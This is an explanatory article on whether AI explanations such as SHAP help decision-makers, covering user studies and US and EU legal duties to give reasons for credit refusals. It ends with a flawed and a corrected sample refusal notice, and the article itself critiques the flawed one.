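Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by showing the prediction first. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one such experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Their diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the relevant parts of the image. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction. When the highlighting led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

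In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to the prediction also left accuracy flat, at 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model didn't change accuracy either. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, but extremely persuasive explanations had less effect than neutral ones. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 found that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

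Explanations don't always raise people's confidence, though. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested different styles of explanation for predictions about business processes, and none changed people's confidence. Explanations based on feature importance made people in the low-accuracy group agree less with the system, which may be good if the system deserves less trust. Counterfactual explanations improved people's performance on the task, although people found them less simple and less satisfying.

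In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations did not change people's confidence or how much of the AI's advice they accepted. Eye tracking showed that people spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to check. An explanation can therefore distract people from checking the decision, even when they say they value it.

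These experiments used different tasks and different kinds of explanation, and most did not test SHAP. In those that compared an explanation with the prediction alone, the explanation usually made people little or no more accurate. The evidence that explanations make people overconfident is weaker, because only some studies found the effect.

### What people say about explanations

Studies that collect opinions tend to be more favorable. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians saw three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Attributions, which came from Integrated Gradients rather than SHAP, did better than counterfactuals and rules on trust, understanding and influence on the clinicians' thinking.

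The model had correctly flagged all five patients in that study as high risk, so more trust was always the right response. The study couldn't show whether the same explanations would also increase trust in a false alarm. Clinicians also reported directly whether each explanation had increased their trust. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* instead compared clinicians' answers with and without an explanation, and found no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding.

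The format of an explanation can affect people's opinions of it as much as its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) found that members of the public and medical students trusted another attribution method, Occlusion-1, more than SHAP and felt they understood it better. Much of this preference seems to have come from liking text more than charts. What people say they find useful may also differ from what they use. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), how useful physicians said the explanations were did not correlate with how much attention they paid to them, and physicians did not look at the explanations more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe.

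Most clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought SHAP was excellent as a quick overview, but they wanted counterfactuals when the prediction seemed uncertain. These preferences fit the mathematics well, because a counterfactual shows how the prediction would change if the inputs were different, which a SHAP chart does not show.

The people in these studies were mostly making decisions or imagining that they were. A refused applicant, by contrast, needs to know whether a decision already made was correct, whether to challenge it and what to do next. Measuring an analyst's accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation helps with any of that. The law does address the applicant's position, but the duties differ between the United States and the European Union.

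### The reasons a US lender must give

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender's statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, such as "you scored 52 and needed 60," isn't enough.

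A list of SHAP values could help the bank choose the reasons. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) proposes using Shapley values to tell declined consumers why they were declined. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't mention SHAP, but it describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. It can also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

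For a model that adds up separate points for each feature, these are exactly the marginal SHAP values for two different sets of background data. The bank's chart uses the first comparison, so the principal reasons would be missed payments (−12) and income (−9). Under the commentary, a bank may use either comparison group, even though the choice can change the order of the reasons.

The match breaks down for a model with interactions, because no feature then has points of its own. SHAP still produces a list, but the bank would have to show that the list meets the legal standard. Two other parts of the commentary make this harder:

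- The reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored. Conditional SHAP values can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, so the marginal rule is safer here.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A factor whose effects cancel can have a SHAP value of zero, and the software's default feature selection can remove a factor altogether.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complicated to understand. In a footnote, it added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. In a 2023 circular, it gave the example of an algorithm that refuses someone credit because of their profession. Telling that person "insufficient projected income"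 would probably not satisfy the law. The Bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance from those years, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

US law requires less explanation than many applicants would want. The commentary says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender can therefore lawfully leave out of the notice the size of each effect, the comparison group and what would have changed the result.

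### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU Court of Justice explained what this right requires in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

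The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

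A list of SHAP values answers part of this by showing which data counted and in which direction, compared with some group. But it doesn't give the information the Court suggested, because the chart shows neither the effect of a change nor the cutoff. A statement such as "With an income of 46 thousand, you would have passed" comes much closer. The Court didn't rule on SHAP or any other particular method, so a national court could still accept attributions as part of a fuller explanation.

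SHAP charts can also be hard to understand. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires of explanations, experts who examined the charts disagreed about whether they helped people understand the model. Some found the format confusing, and two thought the charts could mislead. The experts judged the charts partially suitable for contesting a decision, since a customer would at least know where to ask further questions.

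Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company claiming this protection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. European data protection authorities had already advised companies in 2018 to find simple ways to explain the criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the whole algorithm.

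Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization that used the system. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list of high-risk systems includes those that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

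SHAP values could help to describe the main elements of the decision, but they don't describe the system's role in it. The applicant would also need to know whether the cutoff was applied automatically, whether a loan officer could override it and whether anyone considered information that the model didn't have. Article 86 doesn't specify an explanation method. According to the Act's introductory text, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which would be hard for a SHAP chart that doesn't show the cutoff.

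Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and that the duties for systems on the Act's list of uses, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main high-risk duties, so the postponement may not cover it.

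### One refusal, explained twice

Software can easily turn SHAP values into sentences that claim too much. In an example from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a system tells a refused applicant that a credit score of 580 "contributed -0.35 to the decision". It doesn't name a comparison group. When the applicant asks about a higher income, it replies that the outcome would still depend on how other factors interact with the income. A notice in the same style for the bank's applicant might read:

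> We refused your loan because of your missed payments (−12 points) and your low income (−9 points). Our AI calculated exactly how much each factor contributed. Your years in your current job helped (+3 points). If you clear your missed payments, your score will rise by 12 points and you will qualify.

The three numbers are correct, but most of the claims about them aren't. The −12 is a comparison with the average applicant, not the effect of paying off a debt, and paying it off wouldn't erase the record of missed payments. Job tenure counts in the applicant's favor only in a comparison with all applicants. "Exactly" is too strong because sampling background rows introduces error. The promise in the last sentence could lead the applicant to pay off the debt and then be refused again.

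The bank could instead write:

> We refused your loan automatically because our scoring model gave your application 52 points and we require 60. The main reasons were your missed payments and your income. We found these reasons by comparing you with all past applicants, who scored 70 on average. Missed payments lowered your score by about 12 points and income lowered it by about 9, while your years in your current job raised it by about 3. A comparison with approved applicants would give different figures, and your years in your job would not count in your favor. These figures are estimates, and the one for income could change by about 2 points either way with a different sample of past applicants. When we ran the model again with an income of 46 thousand instead of 30 thousand and everything else the same, the application scored 60, so we would have approved it. This is not a promise about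 a future application, because a new job could change other parts of your score and we may update the model. The figures describe how our model scored you, not what causes people to miss payments. You can contact us if any of your information is wrong or if you want a person to review the decision.

The first paragraph gives the specific reasons that US law requires and describes the model's role, which Article 86 covers. The result for an income of 46 thousand is the kind of information the EU Court suggested. The uncertainty in the third paragraph comes from the earlier estimate for 100 background rows, and the bank would need to calculate it for its own data.

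The second notice is also several times as long as the first, and some applicants may stop reading after the first paragraph. The bank could give each version to a random group of applicants and ask them what the −12 means and whether clearing the missed payments would guarantee approval. If the bank asked only which notice they preferred, applicants might well choose the first.
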